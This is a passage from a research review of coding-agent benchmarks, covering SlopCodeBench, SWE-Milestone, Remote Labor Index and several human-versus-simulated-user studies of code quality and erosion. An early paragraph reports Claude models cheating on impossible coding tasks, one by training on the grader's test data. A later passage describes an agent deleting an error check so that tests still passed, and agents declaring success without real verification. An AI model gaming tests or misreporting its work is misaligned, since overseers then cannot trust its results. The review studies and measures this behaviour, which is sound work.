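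Code quality has improved too. The benchmark FrontierCode grades solutions on quality criteria as well as hidden tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. All three models scored below 50%, but a gain of almost 17 points between successive versions makes METR's findings on models from 2024 and 2025 a poor guide to the quality of the code that current models write.

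Progress against cheating is less clear. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of another set of impossible coding problems, and the later Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. An explicit instruction not to cheat lowered these rates to 37.5% and 20.0%. Mythos Preview also found two kinds of exploit that no earlier model had used, one of which was training on the grader's own test data. Anthropic has said that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance.

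### Whole projects judged against professional work

People can also judge the finished product without any automatic score. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the whole deliverable. Trained evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

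Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked for an overall judgement instead. An overall judgement also leaves an agent with no test suite to exploit, although the agent could still produce work that looks better than it is.

The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. That is about twice the rate of its nearest rivals in Anthropic's table, which gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Because humans judged the work, reward hacking would not easily explain a rise this large.

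However, it is only indirect evidence about code. Many of the projects are in other fields, such as architecture, product design, animation and video. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development (the parts of a system that users do not see), because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform, and projects that required talking to the client. Each project also ends at delivery, so a badly structured program could still count as a success if it worked when delivered.

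## Tests in which agents keep extending their own code

Software usually keeps changing after delivery, and a program that works today may be hard to extend next month. Most coding benchmarks can't detect this problem because they give an agent one complete specification, grade the result and stop. Even the maintainers who reviewed fixes for METR judged single changes to code that people had designed.

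Researchers can measure how an agent's early design choices affect later work only if the agent has to extend its own code. Suppose two agents each write a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. The first puts everything in a single function, while the second separates the code that deals with Python from the code that searches. Both programs pass the same tests. If the next request is to search JavaScript and C++ files too, the second agent adds two small parts, but the first has to restructure its function or copy it twice.

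### How SlopCodeBench works

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, set agents 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. The project page, *slop code bench*, gives the reason for this design: programmers can't know every requirement at the start, and their early decisions often determine how hard later updates will be. One of the problems is a code-search tool with five checkpoints:

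1. Find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. Support JavaScript and C++.
3. Match code by its structure, using placeholders such as `$X` that can stand for any piece of code.
4. Add rules for selecting code and fixing it automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

The agent learns what a checkpoint requires only when it reaches it. It starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder and each later one with the code it wrote before, but without the earlier conversation. The specifications describe the program's inputs and required outputs and leave the internal design to the agent. The agent never sees the grading tests or their results, although it can write and run its own tests. The runs are unattended, but people wrote all the requirements beforehand.

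A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes every test of the new behaviour and every test from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests. The core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the new specification explicitly mentions or shows.

The researchers also measured the quality of the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. The calculation uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by about one with every `if` or loop. Each function *f* has a mass that also depends on its number of source lines (SLOC):

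mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 160, so erosion is 200/360, or 0.56. If the agent builds the next feature into the large function and brings it to a CC of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.69. If it writes five more small functions instead, erosion falls to 0.45.

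Verbosity is the share of lines that do no useful work or repeat other lines:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines of code)

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns. A line counts only once, even if it breaks several rules.

### Many requirements met, few checkpoints solved

None of the 15 models solved any problem at every checkpoint. The table gives the results for seven of them.

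| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
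| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

GPT 5.5 had the best strict rate, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints, but it met the core requirements at two thirds of them. The gap is so large partly because the strict standard requires passing every test. A program with a 98% chance of passing each of 50 independent tests passes all 50 only 36% of the time. A small misreading at checkpoint two also causes every later checkpoint to fail until the agent corrects it, and the agent sees no test results that would reveal the mistake.

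OpenAI's newer models mostly wrote cleaner code than its older ones, while Anthropic's did not. The newest model from either company in these results, GPT 5.5, came out before the GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do in December 2026.

On average, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Either bad early design or harder requirements could explain both changes. The researchers never tested whether an agent would do better if given a well-designed program partway through a problem, so the benchmark results can't separate the two explanations.

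Measured code quality declined more steadily. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem with eight checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. The agent first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but later replaced it with a handwritten loop that repeated the same two branches for each of seven options. Such duplication caused most of the rise in verbosity, while wasteful patterns remained about as common as before.

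### The comparison with human code

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, taking up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
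| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Human code also tends to become more verbose, nearly as often as the agents' code did, but by much less. Popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in hobby projects and 0.37 in projects with at least 10,000 GitHub stars, so the human figures don't depend on a few famous, well-kept projects.

No person attempted the 36 problems, however, and the per-step comparison with human projects is particularly weak. An agent's step adds several features to a small new program and can easily shift its averages, while a step in a mature repository may barely change the averages across a hundred thousand existing lines. Many of the human projects also have reviewers, test suites and contributors who remember past decisions. The agents had none of these, and their main prompt required only that they satisfy the specification.

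The researchers tested the effect of that prompt. One alternative, "anti-slop", warned against oversized functions, needless checks, trivial wrappers and similar faults.

| Model and prompt | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, main prompt | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT 5.4, main prompt | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
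| GPT 5.4, anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.5, main prompt | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the average human repository, and GPT 5.5 came close to the human level of verbosity. Much of the original difference between agents and people therefore came from the agents' instructions. But the prompt mostly lowered the starting levels of erosion and verbosity. The code still got worse at about the same rate from checkpoint to checkpoint, except for GPT 5.4's, which was better at the end than at the start.

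Cleaner code did not mean more solved checkpoints. GPT 5.5 strictly solved 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt and 29 without it. A second prompt, which asked the agent to plan before coding, also reduced erosion but lowered the strict solve rate of all three models. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much erosion hinders an agent. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both the next pass rate (−0.212) and the next checkpoint's cost (0.502). Erosion might matter more to a human reader, or after more than eight checkpoints, but these results don't show that it caused the agents' failures.

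### The same tasks from a clean start

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that SlopCodeBench lacks. The benchmark, originally called EvoClaw, has 98 tasks from the histories of seven open-source projects. In the continuous version, an agent works through a project's tasks in an order that respects their dependencies, and all its changes stay in the code. In the independent version, it attempts each task on the correct code from the project's history, so its earlier mistakes can't affect the result.

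The best models scored over 80% on independent tasks, but the best score in the continuous version was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores are not pass rates. For each task, recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with those it breaks:

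Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An average task has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that must keep passing. If an agent fixes all 17 but breaks 62 others (1% of the existing tests), its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/80, or 22.5%, and its score is 37%. A program can therefore score near 38% even when almost all the old behaviour still works. A fault that the agent never repairs also seems to count again in later tasks. The share of tasks with every test passing was lower, at 13.37% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro.

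The high score on separate tasks is partly a product of the design, because human annotators revised the task descriptions until strong agents typically scored 80% to 90%. But the annotators also rehearsed the full sequences to find missing requirements, so the drop when agents did the same tasks in sequence is good evidence that their own earlier changes made later work harder.

In these runs the agents kept their earlier conversation, shortened when it grew too long, and could run the project's existing tests. The decline in SlopCodeBench therefore can't be entirely due to the lack of memory and tests. Familiarity helped in the middle of a sequence, where agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same tasks done separately, but towards the end they spent more effort on repairs.

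Agents kept adding new features throughout the sequence, but precision soon levelled off. In the fix-and-break model, the problem was more a high *q* than a low *p*. The tests also missed some damage. One task for the programming language Nushell required an error whenever someone used `break` outside a loop. The agent deleted the function that checked for this and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the mistake.

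Newer models did better. In the same harness, Claude Opus rose from 25.85% with version 4.5 to 36.29% with version 4.6, and Claude Sonnet rose from 15.16% to 29.58%. Agents that read and searched more of the code tended to score higher, as did those that ran a moderate number of tests. Agents that kept editing the same files without testing them had the worst results.

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion, though it found a smaller difference. Its benchmark, SWE-STEP, has 168 tasks made from 963 successive pull requests in six Python projects. Testing each change on clean code overstated success by up to 20 percentage points. The agents also added more complexity and technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) than human developers. This is a closer comparison with human work than the one in SlopCodeBench, because the pull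 requests come from projects that people had developed.

### Agent code and human code as a starting point

A long sequence mixes the effects of many changes. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, isolated the effect of one change. They removed the contents of some functions from a working project and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the next task. The same agent then attempted that task twice, once on its own code and once on the original human code.

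On average, the agents did worse on their own code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks require longer changes that often involve several files. Most of the other drops were between 3 and 8 points. The average drop was largest for refactoring, at 8.2 points, compared with about 4 points for fixing bugs.

In a few cases, agents did better extending their own code than human code. GPT-5 scored 3.1 points higher on its own code in one benchmark (one task out of 32) and 0.8 points higher in another (two out of 259), and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 6.2 points higher (one out of 16). GLM scored 13.1 points lower on its own code (34 out of 259). These task counts are inferred from the percentages. Across all models and benchmarks, the two starting points led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and agents did better with the human code in 64.3% of them.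 Each agent attempted each version only once, so individual cases are weak evidence, but chance alone would rarely produce so uneven a split.

Standard complexity measures generally did not explain which version would cause trouble. The best predictors were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. This fits the near-zero correlation between erosion and later success in SlopCodeBench. A short, tidy function can still handle an empty input differently from the original, and the difference may not make any existing test fail until another change depends on it.

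Part of the human advantage may come from the experiment's design. The follow-up tasks came from the history of the human code, so their descriptions and tests may suit that code better. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the original functions in training. The experiment covers a single handover between older models, so it can't show how the disadvantage grows over many changes.

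### A loop that kept improving its programs

The problem remained in November 2026, when *Multi-step SWE* (2026) introduced 69 tasks in which an agent works on one codebase through 5 to 15 dependent steps. Models often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

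Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, designed a loop that addresses this weakness. It runs existing coding agents in three roles:

1. A planner reads the specification, the current code and the last test report. It writes a short plan with at most three priorities, a list of working features to preserve and a way to check the result.
2. A developer carries out the plan and tests the affected parts after each meaningful change. Only the developer can change the program.
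3. A tester receives a frozen copy, runs it and inspects the code. It marks each requirement as verified only if it has evidence, such as a screenshot or a log, and reports everything else as a gap. It can't repair the program.

The next planner receives the tester's report, and the developer continues from the existing code. All three roles use the same model and harness with different instructions and permissions, so the system that improves the program does not itself change.

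The researchers compared this loop with a single ordinary pass by the same agent. The agents never received the benchmark scores. Each cell below gives the results of the ordinary pass, one round of the loop, and three rounds, in that order.

| Measure | Codex with GPT-5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Pi with MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game quality (GameCraft-Bench), out of 100 | 49.6, 59.7, 71.5 | 26.9, 28.6, 49.0 | 42.2, 49.1, 58.8 |
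| Hidden tests passed (ProgramBench) | 60%, 65%, 67% | 45%, 55%, 58% | 36%, 49%, 53% |
| Win rate against other set-ups (FrontierSWE) | 44%, 58%, 71% | 25%, 28%, 44% | 35%, 62%, 64% |

The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 52.25% after three rounds, which matches the average of the nine relative gains in this table. Nearly half of that figure comes from the three gains in win rate, which depend on the opponents. With Codex, the program produced after three rounds had a win rate of 71% in one comparison but only 39% in another, where most opponents came from later rounds. In the second comparison, the win rate reached 73% after ten rounds, compared with 27% for the ordinary pass, so the programs did continue to improve.

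In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and hidden tests of the program's behaviour determine the grade. Most of the gain came in the first round, before any tester's report could influence the developer. The next two rounds added 1.1 percentage points for Codex, 2.2 for OpenCode and 4.0 for Pi. Games gained much more from further rounds. Depth of content makes up 35% of their score, and art and presentation another 35%, areas where there is nearly always something to add. The core mechanics also improved, but they count for only 15%.

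Some of the gain would have come from extra work alone. When the researchers told Codex only to continue developing and testing the game, its score rose from 49.6 to 58.2 over three passes. The loop reached 71.5 with the same number of development passes, though it used about a third more tokens. With only two rounds, it scored 64.8 and used fewer tokens than the three ordinary passes, so the additional planning and testing helped beyond the extra computation.

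Removing parts of the loop also reduced the game score. It fell to 63.4 when the planner could not update its first plan, and to 65.2 when the planner did not receive the test reports. In this setting, agents benefited from building on their own code. When the developer had to rebuild the game from scratch in every round, the score was 63.7 and the loop used 32% more tokens.

This result is compatible with SlopCodeBench. In *Harness-of-Harness*, the agents had the full specification from the start and could design for it, whereas SlopCodeBench agents had to accommodate requirements they could not foresee. The main scores also reward partial progress, so a program's score can rise even if each round breaks something. Yan and colleagues did not measure erosion, duplication or how easily another developer could extend the result. Each score came from one run per task, so it is unclear how much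 the scores would vary between runs.

In their longest experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol built a first-person shooter called *Fusepoint* over 70 rounds and several days. The model started with an empty folder and a written description of a five-minute bomb-defusal mission, including the number of enemies in each area and the possible endings. People had also supplied specialised tools and written guidance on visual style, interfaces and game testing. After the start, they restored network and model access when it failed, but did not help with planning, coding or testing.

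The tester's records show that regressions can accumulate without stopping a project. The number of open issues grew during the first 27 rounds, as the agents added features and found more faults. It began to decline only after about round 49, when the agents added fewer features and spent more time on repairs. By round 70, the system had recorded 81 issues and closed 65. It had reopened 17 at some point because a later change broke behaviour the tester had already verified.

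Those counts include only what the system's own tester found. The researchers did not run the project a second time, compare it with an ordinary agent given the same budget, or grade it with hidden tests. The supplement describes a questionnaire for people who played the game, but the main text gives no scores from it. With 16 known issues, the program would fail SlopCodeBench's strict standard, although Yan and colleagues describe it as a complete and playable game.

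## The same task with and without a person

Researchers can measure what a person adds by giving agents the same tasks with and without a user. Several groups did this in 2026, but only a few of the experiments involved real people. In most, a second language model played the user. Simulated users are cheap and consistent, but they mainly test how an agent handles information delivered in one particular way.

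### Human plans and guidance

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used real people in *LongCLI-Bench*, which gave agents 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average, in projects averaging over 15,000 lines of code. A run succeeded only if it passed every test of both the new and the old behaviour. The researchers had already discarded the assignments that OpenAI's Codex handled well, which partly explains why agents working alone scored so low.

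Agents had full written requirements in all five arrangements:

- **Alone:** the agent made one pass and saw no test results.
- **Self-correction:** the agent made three passes and received feedback from the tests between them.
- **Plan:** a person supplied the main steps in advance, without any code.
- **Guidance:** the agent could ask a person for help up to three times. The person explained what to do next but refused to write code.
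- **Plan and guidance:** the agent had both kinds of human help.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minutes | GPT-5.3-Codex | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 16.7% | 17.6 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| Self-correction | 55.0% | 43.8 | 40.0% | 26.7 |
| Plan | 58.3% | 15.4 | 41.7% | 10.7 |
| Guidance | 58.3% | 39.6 | 45.0% | 25.9 |
| Plan and guidance | 61.7% | 35.4 | 50.0% | 22.4 |

Self-correction with no person involved more than tripled Claude's pass rate. It achieved 85% of the improvement between Claude's worst and best arrangements, and 71% of Codex's. Feng and colleagues nevertheless call the gains from self-correction "marginal" in their abstract, and those from human help "significantly higher".

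The remaining differences are only a few runs, and two equally good arrangements could easily differ by that much. The figures for agents working alone are averages over three runs per task, or 60 runs in total. If the other arrangements also had 60 runs, which fits the percentages, Claude passed 33 with self-correction, 35 with a plan and 37 with both kinds of human help, while Codex passed 24, 25 and 30 respectively.

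Self-correction succeeded because of the test results, not the extra attempts. In three separate attempts without feedback, Claude solved only 25% of the tasks at least once, and Codex only 20%. People had written the tests, and each task took about 40 hours to build, including its requirements, solution and tests. The unattended runs therefore relied on a great deal of human work done beforehand.

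A human plan helped about as much as the test results did, and Claude needed a third as much time with the plan. Those times presumably exclude writing the plan, since Claude finished faster with a plan than without one. The researchers also had a working solution to every task, which may have informed the plans. They did not test a plan written by a model, so it's unclear whether the plan had to come from a person. They also did not combine a human plan with test results, so it's unclear whether a plan would still have helped an agent that could see the tests.

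### Taking over the controls

*ProSoftArena* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate professional software through its graphical interface. In its experiments with people, which used the code editor VSCode, a human expert watched each run, took over the work when the agent made a serious mistake, and then handed control back.

On the harder tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 26.7% to 73.3%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, from 6.7% to 66.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 15 tasks. With GPT-5, the expert stepped in 2.9 times per task and worked for an average of 47.5 seconds. Across the whole benchmark, a person needs about 83 seconds to complete a task at this level. If the VSCode tasks were typical, the expert did a large share of the work, and the result is weak evidence about the value of advice.

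In a second arrangement, the expert helped only when the agent asked. GPT-5 asked 0.3 times per task and succeeded on 33.3% of tasks, only one task more than when it worked alone. Help on request is of little use to an agent that doesn't recognise when it needs it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same option in LongCLI-Bench and asked much more often, an average of 2.4 times out of a possible three.

### Comments on the output alone

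In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had a Claude model write scripts for the 3D program Blender. Each script had to build a scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A human evaluator looked at the rendered picture and commented on visible faults, but never saw the code.

Three groups of runs used increasingly detailed instructions. None of the ten runs in any group produced a correct scene, and every run failed the requirement that objects must not collide. The clearest case came from the group with the most detailed instructions, which told the agent to check for collisions with all objects in the scene:

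1. The agent's script included the ground among those objects. Everything placed on the ground touches it, so the script rejected every position and ran out of time. The evaluator saw that the trees and cars were missing.
2. After that comment, the agent got the trees and cars into the scene, but it had left the house out of the collision checks. The evaluator saw overlapping objects.
3. After the second comment, the agent checked against everything again, including the ground, and the first fault returned.

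The comments were accurate, but a missing tree doesn't show that the ground is the cause. The researchers then added one instruction, to leave the ground out of the collision checks. In each of three new tests, the agent started from scratch and produced a correct scene within three feedback cycles.

The comparison was not entirely equal, because the failed groups had only two cycles. The added instruction also solved a problem that the researchers had already diagnosed and that their own wording had contributed to in the third group. The experiment had one evaluator, one scene and no arm that ran without a person, so it can't show how often such comments fail or whether they were better than no comments. It does help explain why people improved GPT-4's repairs in the study by Olausson and colleagues, where participants could read the failing code and explain the cause.

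### Staged requests and error reports

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* introduced FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in 34 existing software projects, and compared three arrangements with the same final requirements and checks. In the first, the agent received the complete specification and worked in one session. In the second, a simulated user made requests in a fixed order and skipped any that the program already satisfied. In the third, the simulated user also reported errors. When a check failed, a language model described up to two of the problems in a plain-language report, and the agent had at most two chances to correct each stage.

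The table gives the share of tasks completed by all 12 models together and by three of them.

| | Everything upfront | Staged requests | Staged requests and error reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |

Staging the requests raised the completion rate by 11.3 points, although the complete specification contained the same requirements. Smaller portions may be easier to handle, and the order of the requests followed the dependencies between features, so it served as a partial plan. The agent also had more opportunities to work, with one response in the first arrangement, about 3.3 in the second and about 5.6 in the third. A harness that split the specification into ordered parts might have produced much the same gain without a user.

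The error reports added 16 completed tasks for Grok 4.6 but only two each for GPT-6 Astra and Hy3. Astra had fewer failures left to correct, while Hy3 had many but could rarely use the reports to fix them. Each model attempted each task once per arrangement, so a difference of two tasks may be due to chance.

Of the 733 stages that failed on the first response, 113 (15.4%) recovered within the two corrections. The final grade depended only on the finished program, so an agent could still repair an earlier failure while it worked on a later request. This may help explain how completed tasks rose by 12.5 points despite the low recovery rate. In 20.9% of the cases where an agent fixed an individual requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet, and 11.4% of the requirements that had once worked failed a later check.

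Many failures would have been obvious to anyone who tried the program, even someone who couldn't read code. In 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent had either not tested what the user would do or tested a substitute. For example, an agent might show that its new merging function worked in isolation while the live service still used the old one.

A user also knows things that the agent cannot discover. The benchmark has 147 later requirements, and 85 of them depend on information that was unavailable earlier in the task. Only 16 were predictable enough for an agent to implement early with little risk. The agents with the complete specification were given all 147 at the start. An unattended agent would not have that advantage when users are still deciding what they want.

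### Requirements that emerge in conversation

On other benchmarks, a simulated user helped little or made results much worse. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares autonomous and interactive agents on 101 command-line tasks. The autonomous agent received the complete specification and had six hours. The interactive agent received a partial request and had ten hours, during which a scripted user supplied the rest in pieces. The script also included corrections, changed constraints and occasional traps, such as a request to bundle up sensitive files.

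Across 11 models in the Claude Code harness, the average pass rate was 46.8% with the user and 47.4% without. The agent succeeded only with the user in 17.9% of cases and only without the user in 18.5%. The effect depended on the harness. With the user, Qwen3.8 Max's pass rate fell one point in Claude Code but rose 15.7 points in Codex, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose about one point in Claude Code and fell nine in Codex.

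The agents followed the latest message well but often lost track of earlier ones. They handled successive changes to the requirements in 98.8% of the relevant situations, but kept earlier constraints in only 54.4% and dealt properly with conflicting instructions in 29.3%. Some treated a small addition as a replacement for the whole goal. An agent could also discuss a constraint correctly and then deliver something that violated it.

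*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss. The researchers adapted 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and modelled their simulated user on senior developers in recorded coding sessions. This user began with a brief, vague request, inspected the code, and revealed exact requirements over several messages. Agents working without the user received all the requirements at the start.

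Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% without the user to 26.7% with the user, and GPT-5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Both agents took more than three times as many steps with the user. The success rate of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

In a review of 287 failed runs, technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labeled causes. Another 12% of the labels were for cases where the simulated user never mentioned a necessary requirement, which was not the agent's fault. The simulated user could read and search the code but couldn't run it, so the agent didn't get the kind of error report that FeatureLoop supplied.

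Revealing the requirements slowly accounts for only part of the loss. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the demanding simulated user with a more cooperative one, who handed over the requirements on request, Opus 4.8's success rate rose only from 22.7% to 29.3%. Keeping the demanding user but having GPT-5.5 play it instead of Claude Opus 4.7 raised the rate about as much, from 22.7% to 30.7%.

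### Four simulated users on the same projects

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-JOURNEY*, varied the user's expertise and habits by having one model, GLM-5.2, play four different users. The benchmark has 30 long tasks, averaging about 20 subtasks each. The score is the share of tests of the requested functions that pass at the end, so partly finished work counts.

| How the agent received the task | Average score of 11 models |
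|---|---|
| All requirements at once, no user | 60.31% |
| Non-coder | 21.82% |
| Product manager | 28.41% |
| New developer | 34.12% |
| Software architect | 75.94% |

The simulated architect agreed on an approach before the work began, then checked the work systematically and reported the evidence. GLM-5.2, which played the user, could run the hidden tests, so the architect's advantage may resemble self-correction in LongCLI-Bench, with test results reaching the agent through a conversation. The agent could also run more commands. It was allowed up to 250 after each message, and sessions with the architect averaged about 26 exchanges, which allowed roughly 6,500 commands, compared with a limit of 2,000 for the agent without a user.

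The other three users checked little or nothing. The non-coder described problems vaguely, changed goals partway through and sometimes insisted on the wrong approach. Sessions with the product manager lasted fewer than eight exchanges on average, although each task had about 20 subtasks. A session could end once the simulated user believed the work was finished, even if the code would have failed the tests.

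Deng and colleagues gave the simulated non-coder a changing goal to make the test more demanding, so the 21.82% is not an estimate of how real non-coders fare. They based the four simulated users on about 2,300 recorded sessions, but only 27 of those involved non-coders, and the people in those 27 were unusually likely to keep a stable goal.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulated user resemble a real one. They selected 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. For each task, the model playing the user received an analysis of what the original user had wanted and when that person had stepped in. It sent messages to the new agent only when a similar situation arose.

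Four human judges compared real conversations with simulated ones and mistook the simulation for the real user 46% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulated messages therefore looked human, but this doesn't show that a simulated user would notice the same faults as a person or give equally useful advice.

All the agents in this benchmark worked with a user, so the benchmark can't measure the effect of having one. Agents with higher pass rates needed fewer corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs with an average of 1.38 corrections, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between pass rate and corrections was −0.92. Some of this relationship is unavoidable, since an agent that makes more mistakes both fails more often and gives the user more to correct.

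Much of the apparent rescuing and spoiling in RealCLI could be ordinary variation between runs. In SWE-Together, each model attempted every task twice under the same conditions. Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its individual runs but succeeded both times on only 52% of the tasks, so its two runs had different outcomes on about 22% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's two runs differed on about 38%. In RealCLI, the outcomes with and without a user differed in 36.4% of runs, though the benchmarks are too different to subtract one rate from the other.

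### Why the results disagree

The presence of a user was never the only difference between the arms:

| Benchmark | User | What the unattended agent received | What the user supplied | Score without and with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCLI-Bench | Person | Full requirements and test results over three passes | A plan and up to three answers, in place of test results | 55.0%, 61.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
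| ProSoftArena | Person | The full task | Corrections made by hand | 26.7%, 73.3% (GPT-5, harder tasks) |
| FeatureLoop | Simulation | Full specification, one session | Ordered requests and error reports | 40.3%, 64.1% |
| RealCLI | Simulation | Full specification, six hours | The specification in pieces, changed constraints and traps, over ten hours | 47.4%, 46.8% |
| SWE-Interact | Simulation | Full specification, one session | A vague request, then gradual corrections | 50.7%, 26.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
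| SWE-Journey | Simulation | Full specification, up to 2,000 commands | Gradual requests, with systematic checks only from the architect | 60.3%, between 21.8% and 75.9% |

Users helped most when they supplied something the unattended agent lacked, such as a plan, an error report or their own work. The large losses came from experiments that withheld a complete specification, which a person had to write, and conveyed it imperfectly through conversation instead. The fall from 50.7% to 26.7% in SWE-Interact is therefore better evidence that a complete written specification helps than that people hinder agents.

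FeatureLoop also revealed requirements gradually, but its agents did better with the user than without. Its requests came in a sensible order and covered every missing requirement, whereas the user in SWE-Interact sometimes left one out altogether. FeatureLoop's error reports came from running the program, while SWE-Interact's user could only inspect the code.

Agents sometimes forgot constraints, which reduced the benefit of conversation even when the user had stated everything. In a long exchange, an agent has to piece together the current specification from many messages, some of which amend earlier ones, whereas an agent given a full specification can reread one document before it finishes. Keeping an updated list of requirements in a file might prevent part of the loss without reducing the user's involvement.

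In RealCLI and SWE-Interact, more work did not make up for missing information. RealCLI gave interactive agents four extra hours, and interactive runs in SWE-Interact cost two to three and a half times as much as the others. In FeatureLoop, the extra sessions came with complete requests, so the benchmark can't show how much of the gain came from the additional work and how much from the information.

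### What the user contributed

New requirements are the hardest human contribution to replace, as the fix-and-break model predicted. More than half of FeatureLoop's later requirements depended on new information.

The person's role in catching errors is easier to replace, as the fix-and-break model also predicted. In LongCLI-Bench, test results alone produced most of the gain. In FeatureLoop, automatic checks found the errors and a language model described them. In an ordinary project, though, someone has to write the checks. Until then, a user who tries the program may be the only source of information about its errors.

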